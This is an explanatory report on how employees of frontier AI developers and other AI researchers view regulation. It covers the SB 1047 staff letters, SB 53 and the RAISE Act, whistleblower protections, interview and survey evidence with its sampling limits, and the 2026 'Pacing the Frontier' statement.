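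There appears to be no letter against the bill from frontier developers' staff. That is weak evidence of how many opposed it, since an OpenAI or Google employee who disliked the bill could leave the argument to the company's lobbyists. Supporters at those companies had to contradict their employer in public, so their 37 signatures are stronger evidence of conviction than those of Anthropic's staff.

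The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards, and they called the bill a meaningful step forward. Someone could have signed mainly for the whistleblower protection while disliking another clause, but all the signatories wanted the governor to approve a binding law that included testing and liability.

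The staff were responding to an actual bill, which matters because support for SB 1047 in polls depended heavily on how the pollster described it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found 28% in favour. A poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, described tests and reasonable safeguards against catastrophes, and found 77% in favour.

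### The companies' positions

OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and that rules for AI should come from the federal government. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the June letter, responded in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They told California's leaders that AI companies "are racing to build Artificial General Intelligence" and might create critical dangers on the way.

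Anthropic's position changed after the bill was amended. On 15 August, the day of the amendments, The Nation reported that no major AI company supported the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to the governor that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain and still found parts of it concerning. The staff who signed the September letter were also backing this softer version.

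The companies objected much less to protecting whistleblowers. Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters about SB 1047 but wrote little about its whistleblower protections, according to The Markup (2024). They may have had no objection, or may have thought objecting would look bad a few months after the revelations about OpenAI's exit agreements.

### Researchers against the bill, and the veto

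Several prominent AI researchers opposed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that it would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) notes that her AI company had raised $230 million. Andrew Ng wanted lawmakers to target specific abuses, such as deepfake pornography, instead of the models. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech also wrote open letters against the bill.

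Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that the bill would kill open-source AI. Its rules also covered modified versions of a model. If Meta had published a model's weights after careful testing, and a stranger had spent $50,000 retraining it to help with cyberattacks, Meta might have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. A company could avoid that legal risk by never publishing weights, which would hurt the startups and universities that relied on them. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, thought instead that the bill would make open models safer, and therefore more attractive to the developers who build on them.

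The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* calls some of the requirements "technically infeasible", while the staff called testing and safeguards feasible. Each side could be right about a different duty. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a weapon, but it can't test every version that other people might later make. The staff who signed knew more than most critics about what their companies could test, but they may have thought less about the effects on small firms.

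These objections show that AI researchers in general were divided. They are weaker evidence about the views of safety staff at frontier developers, because Li, Ng and the university researchers did not work at such a company.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He argued that small specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Large models, he wrote, would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI was heading.

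Newsom was right that a cheap model trained only on biology could escape the bill and still be dangerous. But legislators could have covered such models as well as the large ones. His point about high-risk settings applies better to a system that screens loan applications than to one that might help someone build a weapon, because a would-be attacker can use an ordinary chatbot at home. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

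Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach to regulating AI "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, co-led by Li. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group reported in 2025 that evidence for some of the gravest risks, including AI helping novices with biological weapons, had grown since its March draft. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on this work. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025), and Newsom signed it exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047.

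New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, with the agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, published | Yes, published "in detail" |
| Limit on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No; removed in negotiations |
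| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents, if no life is in immediate danger | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Its own whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The laws that passed mainly require disclosure, but they also require a developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so skipping a promised test can now be illegal. The developer still writes the framework, though, and can weaken it by publishing the change with its reasons. Neither law prevents a company from openly lowering its standards in response to a less careful rival.

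The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Hochul negotiated the maximum fine under the RAISE Act down from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. At its November 2026 rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. A fine that small would hardly deter a company that expected to gain a week on its competitors, although the bad publicity might.

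California has since partly returned to the approach of SB 1047. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act seems to have prompted a staff letter like the one for SB 1047. Staff had less reason to write one, since OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it. Staff who had wanted testing and liability may have seen the new laws as a useful start, or as too weak to be worth a campaign, but the 2024 signatures don't show which.

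The laws' sponsors don't think disclosure will be enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the lead sponsors of the California and New York laws and a third law in Illinois called on the labs to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development that outsiders could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see such an agreement as a replacement for legislation.

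### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 partly addresses the Right to Warn letter's complaint about dangers that break no law. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's work poses a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no rule. But it covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the gravest risks, and only when they report to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. An engineer on a product team might not qualify. The law also doesn't protect a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper, which the June signatories had wanted to be free to do as a last resort.

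Other state laws fill some of the gaps. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise advises companies that people fired for raising concerns about weak AI safeguards may be able to sue under the general labour laws of California and New York.

Companies have also written their own policies for staff who raise concerns. OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish one, in October 2024, and had expanded it from 3 pages to 13 by January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises AI company insiders, reviews the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Staff can now report a breach of the Preparedness Framework as a separate kind of concern, and OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports within two working days. But it does not explicitly promise the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, and the policy does not make its ban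 on retaliation legally enforceable beyond what the law already provides.

Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI found in January that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. Google DeepMind had told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy was public, but cited Google's general code of conduct and internal policies. OpenAI told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, but not reports to regulators.

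AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they report a serious concern, even inside the company. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reports are riskier, since most people probably tell their employer first. The legal gap is clearer, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial regulation, protects only whistleblowers who have also gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A researcher who took a warning only to her company's board would have no claim under it.

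The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to cover safety concerns that existing laws miss, especially outside California. Congress had not passed it when AIWI wrote in January 2026, and there was no public sign by early December that it had passed since, so how safely a researcher can report a danger still depends largely on the state she works in. No staff letter supporting the bill is on record, although it comes closer than SB 1047 did to what the thirteen signatories asked for in June 2024.

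## Interviews and surveys of AI researchers

The staff letters of 2024 show that some employees wanted a binding law, but not how many of their colleagues agreed. A representative survey of safety staff at frontier developers could settle that, but nobody appears to have published one. Existing studies cover either small groups of experts or AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work at frontier developers.

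### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

The most detailed answers come from interviews conducted in August and September 2025 about automated AI research. The interviewer invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, they worried that it would amplify every other danger by making AI generally more capable. In 17, they feared that AI would improve faster than people could understand it or governments could respond. Many still doubted the most dramatic forecasts, and 16 interviews included technical reasons why progress might not become explosive, such as a shortage of computing power. But only two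 participants dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself.

The choice of topic may have raised the figure of 20. Participants had spent most of the conversation on automated AI research before the interviewer asked how worried they were. The interviewer had also already asked whether they had read a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over the work during 2027. Researchers who think the whole idea is silly also have less reason to accept an invitation to discuss it.

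The recruitment could have had a similar effect. At the end of each interview, the interviewer asked for other researchers to approach, a method called snowball sampling. This helps to reach busy people who ignore emails from strangers, but interviewees often recommend people who think as they do. The interviewer tried to counter this by asking for researchers with different views and seeking out contrarians.

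One person devised the categories for the answers, then used a language model to help find and classify the relevant passages. Nobody measured how often a second reader would have classified them differently, so a count such as 17 out of 25 might well be off by one or two.

The interviews are also more than a year old, and the same 25 people might give quite different answers today. One researcher at a frontier developer suggested watching for AI that could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and guessed that this was about five doublings in task length away. At the researcher's assumed pace of one doubling every four months, AI would reach that point in spring 2027. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so AI may already have passed it.

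### What they said about competition and money

Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. A company may gain a bigger lead over its rivals by using such a system to speed up its own research than by selling access to it.

The need for revenue, however, gives companies a reason to sell access to their best models. In six interviews, researchers brought up differences in business models and company culture. A company that depends on selling access to its models can't easily keep the best one to itself, while a lab inside a large technology company can do so more easily. One frontier researcher saw "vast incentives" to sell, because AI companies know far less about other industries than their customers do. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the strongest for itself. In three interviews,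 researchers doubted that any company could protect its lead for long, since employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and rivals make the same discoveries.

If the 17 are right, public launch dates will reveal less and less about how competition affects safety.

Only three of the 25 interviews included the specific worry that competition would push companies to use automated researchers too quickly. That number is surprisingly low given how often AI companies bring up their rivals, but none of the 14 main questions asked whether competition weakens safeguards. The three interviewees raised the worry themselves, and some of the other 22 might have agreed if asked.

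A former employee of a frontier developer was particularly worried that the first company to automate its research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. In the race models, a prize that large gives developers the strongest reason to sacrifice safety. Researchers who believe the prize is that large could conclude either that governments must slow all developers down or that their own company must win.

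### Red lines and transparency

A red line is a limit set in advance that AI should not cross, or that should trigger a strong response if it does. One example the interviewer sometimes raised was a treaty barring AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea for automated AI research, and even supporters saw problems.

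The main attraction of red lines is that a fixed limit leaves little room for argument. A former frontier researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". They are crude, but everyone can see what the rule is. A company under pressure from a rival would find it easier to reinterpret a vague duty to be careful than to persuade itself that a clear limit did not apply. Another participant pointed out that a red line is useless if it is set after the danger has arrived.

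The first objection was that a limit precise enough to enforce may no longer match the danger. Suppose a law banned any model that scored above 90% on a test of AI research skills. Inspectors could easily check the score, but a harmless model might exceed 90% and a dangerous one might score 85%. A vaguer ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would match the danger better, but companies could dispute what it covered. For instance, programmers have long used software to improve other software, and nobody wants to ban that.

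Enforcement was another concern. A researcher at a frontier developer thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were complying. Some participants thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

Others objected to the timing. A second frontier researcher expected that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without causing much trouble and the ban would then delay useful work. This researcher wanted rules that could change as AI developed.

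Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency. They suggested making companies report how far they had automated their research, giving outsiders a better view of internal models, and keeping people meaningfully in charge. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked directly. Their preference makes sense if they were unsure how AI would develop, because a reporting rule is useful under many forecasts, while a fixed limit is useful only if the people who set it anticipated the right danger.

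A researcher who rejects red lines may still want a law. One participant at a nonprofit asked for "mandatory reporting and monitoring", which is the kind of external regulation in California's SB 53 and much milder than a ban.

The interviewer asked which red lines should trigger a big response by "AI developers or governments", so a researcher could endorse one while thinking only of voluntary company policies. The split over red lines therefore doesn't show how many researchers wanted regulation. The published results also don't show how many of the seven frontier researchers worked on safety.

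### Why company and academic researchers differed

Researchers at frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's inability to come up with truly original ideas. All the participants at frontier companies said they discussed self-improving AI regularly at work. One of them was impressed that their company's leaders raised the risks themselves and encouraged staff to think about them.

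Some academics had hardly considered the subject. One participant said that a researcher who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another, comparing academia with the companies, said academics felt they would lose funding if they talked about it.

Company researchers have seen unpublished models and watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. One said this first-hand experience of rapid progress was a large part of the difference in views. But company researchers are also self-selected, because people who believe strongly in advanced AI are more likely to leave a university for a frontier developer. Sceptics in the interviews noted that the companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their technology can do.

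If company staff are more worried than academics, the reason could be better information, beliefs they held before joining, or their employer's influence. Interviewing the same people before they joined a frontier developer and again two years later could partly separate these explanations, but this study interviewed each person only once.

Some participants also questioned how far other countries share Silicon Valley's expectations. A Chinese professor said companies in China were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to use AI to make money. If this was typical of Chinese companies in 2025, American developers who refused to slow down for fear of China may have overestimated how hard their Chinese competitors were racing towards self-improving AI. But this is one professor's impression, and Chinese companies could catch up without aiming for self-improving AI.

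### What company experts supported in 2023

GovAI's *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) is the closest thing to a survey of safety staff. In April and May 2023, GovAI invited 92 leading experts on AI safety and governance to rate 50 statements about what AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at companies GovAI classed as "AGI labs", which included Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

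Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Company staff averaged 1.54 across all statements, higher than the other groups, but were less enthusiastic about some of them.

| What developers should do | Company staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices, on average | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
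| Let researchers from rival companies examine powerful models before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tell rival companies before releasing a powerful model | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Tell an appropriate government body before releasing one | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Company staff thus seemed more willing to let other researchers examine their models than to notify the government. They were also less keen than other respondents on pausing development when a model showed sufficiently dangerous abilities (an average of 1.4 against 1.9). Of the practices listed, a pause would probably put a company at the greatest disadvantage in a race.

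These gaps could be due to chance, because none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant. The difference in the overall average was significant, but that test pooled every rating, and each person gave up to 50. One person's ratings tend to be similar, so pooling them overstates the certainty of a comparison between 25 people and 13.

A few basic precautions had almost unanimous support. For instance, 98% of the 51 respondents agreed that developers should commission outside audits before releasing powerful models. That is everyone but one person, so at least 24 of the 25 company staff must have agreed.

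But GovAI asked what developers should do, not whether the law should require it. It also kept the statements short and general, and suspects that more detailed ones would have drawn less agreement. People can easily support pausing in principle without knowing who decides, how long the pause lasts, and whether rivals must pause too.

GovAI chose people for their expertise, so the sample probably leaned towards senior researchers whom its staff knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 gave their affiliation as Google DeepMind, one as Anthropic and none as OpenAI. The other company staff stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how evenly the 25 company respondents were spread across the companies.

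GovAI also held a workshop for the people it had invited, and 21 attended. Participants said that obstacles to better practices included companies' possible unwillingness to give up profit for safety unless their competitors did too, and the belief that "if we do not get there first, a less responsible actor will". They also mentioned binding regulation as one way to put pressure on the companies. The workshop kept speakers' identities confidential, so these remarks may have come from company staff or from the companies' critics.

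### Larger surveys of the field

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019, before the present race began (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Sixty-eight per cent thought the field should give AI safety, broadly defined, a higher priority.

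That view is about research, and people who hold it do not necessarily support government control. The respondents placed high trust in scientific associations and international bodies to shape AI in the public interest, but relatively little in national governments such as those of the US and China. A researcher might therefore want strong rules but not trust a national government to write them.

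The respondents did not give competition between countries much weight either. They rated the importance of managing 13 problems on a scale from 0 to 3, and reducing the risks of US–China competition over AI came last, at 1.8. The American public gave it 2.5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the wording played a part, because someone could consider the risk serious but doubt that companies and governments could manage it.

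*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey from summer 2024, which invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed answers from 4,260. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the British public in earlier surveys. The two groups agreed on the three most common harms, which were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

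When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their biggest worry about AI, about 3% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that could end or permanently cripple humanity. Another 4% named problems with controlling AI or aligning it with human values. These figures are much lower than the 20 out of 25 in the interviews, but the questions were very different. The survey counted only each researcher's top worry, so someone who ranked existential risk second to malicious use would not be in the 3%. The 2024 respondents also chose their answers freely, while the 2025 interviewees had just been discussing self-improving AI.

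Survey results can depend on whether respondents may express more than one worry. In a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern each of several scenarios deserved, 73% said AI-enabled biological weapons deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Two thirds of the 2024 respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. They might well support legal liability, but the question didn't specify a law or whether a researcher, a manager or the company should pay. Some answers also varied by employer. Researchers at firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI, but many of those firms don't build frontier models.

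Questions that do mention regulation can produce answers that seem contradictory. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 250 AI researchers, who rated policies on AI that might have feelings or other experiences. They averaged −0.09, almost exactly neutral, on whether governments should regulate such systems now, compared with 0.81 for the public. But they averaged −1.17 on whether governments should never regulate them, a firmer rejection than the public's −0.99. Someone could cite the first result to claim that researchers don't want regulation, or the second to claim that they do. Both questions concern AI with experiences, and the researchers may have quite different views on rules against cyberattacks.

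The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also surveyed 1,013 AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, both experts and the public want more regulation. Together, this evidence indicates that many AI researchers want some government rules. It remains unknown how many would support licensing or a limit on the speed of development.

### How a low response rate can mislead

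A hypothetical survey is sent to 1,000 safety staff, 400 of whom (40%) want the government to license frontier models. The table shows the results if people on one side are four times as likely to reply as people on the other.

| Who replies | Replies in favour | Replies against or undecided | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| 20% of supporters and 5% of the rest | 80 | 30 | 73% |
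| 5% of supporters and 20% of the rest | 20 | 120 | 14% |

The second row might describe a survey run by a group that campaigns for regulation, and the third a survey run by a company that opposes it. The staff hold the same views in every row. Surveying ten times as many people wouldn't help, because the replies would be just as unbalanced.

A high response rate limits how much non-respondents could change a survey's result. In GovAI's survey, 50 of the 92 people invited supported outside audits. Even if all 41 who didn't reply opposed them, 54% of the whole group would still be in favour. By the same calculation, support among the 3,030 people invited to the 2019 survey could be anywhere from 12% to 94%, given the 68% it reported.

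Those extremes are unlikely. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with nonrespondents and found that respondents were more likely to be academics and had somewhat less influential publication records, but saw no sign of a worrying bias overall. That is reassuring, but researchers with similar jobs and publications can still disagree about AI safety, and those who care about it may be more willing to spend 17 minutes on a survey.

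The 2024 survey's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it, but the 4,260 people in the analysis are only 4.3% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

Most of these studies sampled a different population from frontier developers' staff, so they would not have measured those employees' views even if everyone had responded.

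| People asked | Date | Number included | Known to work at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 2019 | 524 of 3,030 | Not reported separately |
| Experts on AI safety and governance | 2023 | 51 of 92 | 25, counting Microsoft and Meta |
| Authors of AI papers | 2024 | 4,260 of 99,516 | Not reported separately |
| Researchers interviewed on automated AI research | 2025 | 25 of 182 | 7, plus 4 former staff |

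In the 2024 survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The remaining 23%, or about 980 people, worked in industry or government, and only a tiny share of them could have been at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Surveys that find respondents through their publications are also likely to miss company staff who do not publish, including some who test unreleased models.

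### Asking the staff themselves

AIWI has designed a survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns they might raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies deal with concerns. AIWI promised a report, but no results were public by early December 2026.

Those running such a survey have to convince employees that nobody can identify them, while keeping out people who only pretend to work at a frontier developer. AIWI lets respondents leave out their employer's name and does not record their IP addresses. To catch impostors, it includes questions only an insider should be able to answer and looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey. A nervous employee might notice that the survey's page promises "no metadata collection" in one place but in another describes monitoring metadata on how people complete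 the survey.

The survey's results could be valuable even if they don't represent the whole workforce. If fifty employees at one company independently described the same obstacle to reporting a danger, that would be worth investigating whatever their colleagues thought. But the survey's stated topics don't include which laws staff support. AIWI also campaigns on AI law, which may attract respondents who share its aims.

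Nobody appears to have polled AI developers' staff on whether they would join a coordinated pause. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, suggests asking employees whether they would stop working on making AI more capable for a few months if enough staff at every other frontier developer did the same. If the idea proved popular, a website would collect confidential pledges and publish the names only once enough people at each company had signed.

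Asking safety staff whether they would stop work if their rivals' staff stopped too is useful for studying the effect of competition. Suppose 5% would stop alone, but 45% would stop if their rivals' staff did too. The additional 40% would be people who keep working despite their worries because of competition, or because stopping alone would be futile. If both figures were 5%, competition would explain very little. Asking whether AI is moving too fast can't distinguish between these cases.

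The closest existing figure is from 2019, when Zhang and colleagues found that 31% of respondents said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. That question was only about weapons and acting alone. Resigning is also harder than saying one would, especially for the many researchers at American companies who are on work visas. According to the LessWrong proposal, they would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

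A stoppage might also become less effective each year. One professor in the 2025 interviews expected that companies with self-improving AI would need far fewer researchers, and the proposal's author agreed with a commenter that staff may be running out of time to make a major difference. The commenter also estimated that the developers they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need those developers' staff to join.

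Open letters are much easier to organise than interviews or surveys, but they don't count the people who disagree. More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, while the two most relevant studies together included 32 current employees of frontier developers.

The companies could solve part of the problem, since each has a complete list of its safety staff. An outside organisation could send everyone on the list an anonymous survey and publish the response rate with the answers. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI (Anthropic, 2026), but neither it nor any other frontier developer appears to have published a survey of what its own staff think about regulation.

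## The 2026 staff statement on pacing AI development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They want the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development in case the world needs them, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. No other public document records the views of so many employees of frontier developers, although their shared view is fairly mild.

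The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. (Encode AI, then called Encode Justice, had co-sponsored SB 1047.) The next day Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Signing was therefore less risky for their employees than backing SB 1047 was for OpenAI staff in 2024, who were contradicting their employer. This makes a signature on the 2026 statement weaker evidence of conviction.

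### The argument and the request

The signatories argue in six steps:

1. AI could make the future dramatically better, but it might not.
2. The leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research.
3. Nobody can easily predict how much this will speed up progress, but AI could start to advance faster than people can understand or control it.
4. Industry, governments and society may therefore need to buy time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.
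5. Each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.
6. The world lacks the tools to slow all the leading developers together.

They end by asking Washington for one thing: to back work between countries on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

The statement doesn't specify the tools, but a hypothetical agreement shows what might be needed. Suppose the US and China agreed that no company would use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Inspectors would need a technical way to check what a company's chips had been doing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz cites research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with human extinction from AI. The research found that outsiders can reproduce a model's internal calculations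 exactly if the developer reports enough detail. An inspector could then rerun a sample of a company's work and check whether the results match the company's report. The governments would also have to agree on who inspects, what happens to a company that cheats, and when the limit ends.

Much of the coverage did not distinguish preparing for a slowdown from wanting one. A CNN wire story was headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026). In September, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* reported that more than 1,000 AI researchers had endorsed a coordinated slowdown (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). But *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a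 pause" (Nolan, 2026).

Politicians can also read more into the statement than it says. Representative Josh Gottheimer backed it on 4 August while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Many signatories may want such rules, but someone who opposed mandatory testing, liability and licensing could have signed in good conscience.

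The fifth step is the most relevant to whether competition makes developers careless. More than a thousand insiders, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, publicly agreed that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. This is strong evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure. But they were describing the speed of research, and a company that can't slow its research could still run every safety test it had promised.

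### Who signed

A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* made on the first day lists 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Of the 1,134 total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 came from Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers such as Thinking Machines and Mistral. Mowshowitz pointed out that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing.

Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the number of signatories reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August. By then they included Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now has his own AI company.

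Many senior people signed, including Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Jared Kaplan. Mark Chen, who is chief research officer at OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta, and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind. The signatories also include non-researchers, among them recruiters, sales staff and a content producer.

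Roughly a third of Google's signatories stayed anonymous, compared with about a quarter of Anthropic's and less than a fifth of OpenAI's and Meta's. Google's staff may have felt more exposed because their employer responded publicly only by saying it was committed to developing AI safely, according to 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg. But employer support can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic supported the statement and more than a hundred of its staff still signed anonymously.

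### What share of the staff signed

Andrew Trask, who founded the nonprofit OpenMined, estimated the participation rates on the first evening. He searched the website for each company's name to count its signatories, then divided each count by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | Signatories in the first-day copy | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Estimated share |
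|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 191, from all of Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | — | — | — |

The LinkedIn totals are the weakest part of the estimate. Some people keep a former employer on their profile, some contractors list the company they work for, and some employees have no profile at all. If a fifth of the Anthropic profiles belonged to people who didn't work there, the true share would be 12.3% instead of 9.8%.

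Trask may also have counted too many signatories, because a search for every appearance of a company's name could count people twice if they also left a comment. But only 22 of the first-day commenters were from Anthropic, so double counting them would change the company's share by less than half a percentage point.

The Google figure has a bigger problem, because Trask apparently divided the number of signatories from all of Google by the number of staff at DeepMind alone. The signatories include a security officer at Google Cloud. If a quarter of the 199 Google signatories worked outside DeepMind, about 1.5% of DeepMind's staff signed.

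None of these corrections changes the ranking. Anthropic's staff were much more likely to sign than OpenAI's, who were more likely than DeepMind's. This fits Anthropic's reputation for attracting people who worry about AI, but its chief executive's signature may also have encouraged his staff to sign.

OpenAI had 15 known signatories on the 2024 SB 1047 letter and 330 on the first day of the 2026 statement. Because its workforce was also much larger by then, the share of its employees who signed rose only from under 2% to about 3%, even though the company had opposed the bill and endorsed the statement.

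Trask made his count when the statement had been public for less than a day, and another 190 people signed over the next five days. Those later signers clearly weren't opponents, so the estimate doesn't show that 90% of Anthropic's staff or 97% of OpenAI's disagreed. Some of the people who never signed surely did disagree, but the signatures don't show how many.

### The public comments

Seventy signatories added a comment on the first day, speaking for themselves rather than their companies. Their reasons for signing vary much more than the shared statement suggests.

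| Content of the comment | Number out of 70 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Blames competition between companies or countries | 19 | Leo Gao (OpenAI), Jon Wolverton (Google), Grace Atwood (Anthropic) |
| Asks for binding rules | 4 | Francesca Surraco (Anthropic), Ullas Gargi (Meta) |
| Fears giving governments or a few others too much power | 4 | Joshua Achiam (OpenAI), Luke Drago (Thinking Machines) |
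| Puts rivalry with China or the American lead first | 2 | Alex Zhao and Dylan Moore (both OpenAI) |

Two people appear in two rows, and 43 comments don't fit any row. Most of those 43 are about how fast AI is advancing or the need to prepare. The count of 19 could easily be off by two or three. It includes Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, who wrote that no single lab can pace "a frontier everyone else is racing toward". It excludes an Anthropic employee who wrote only that nobody can slow down unless everyone does.

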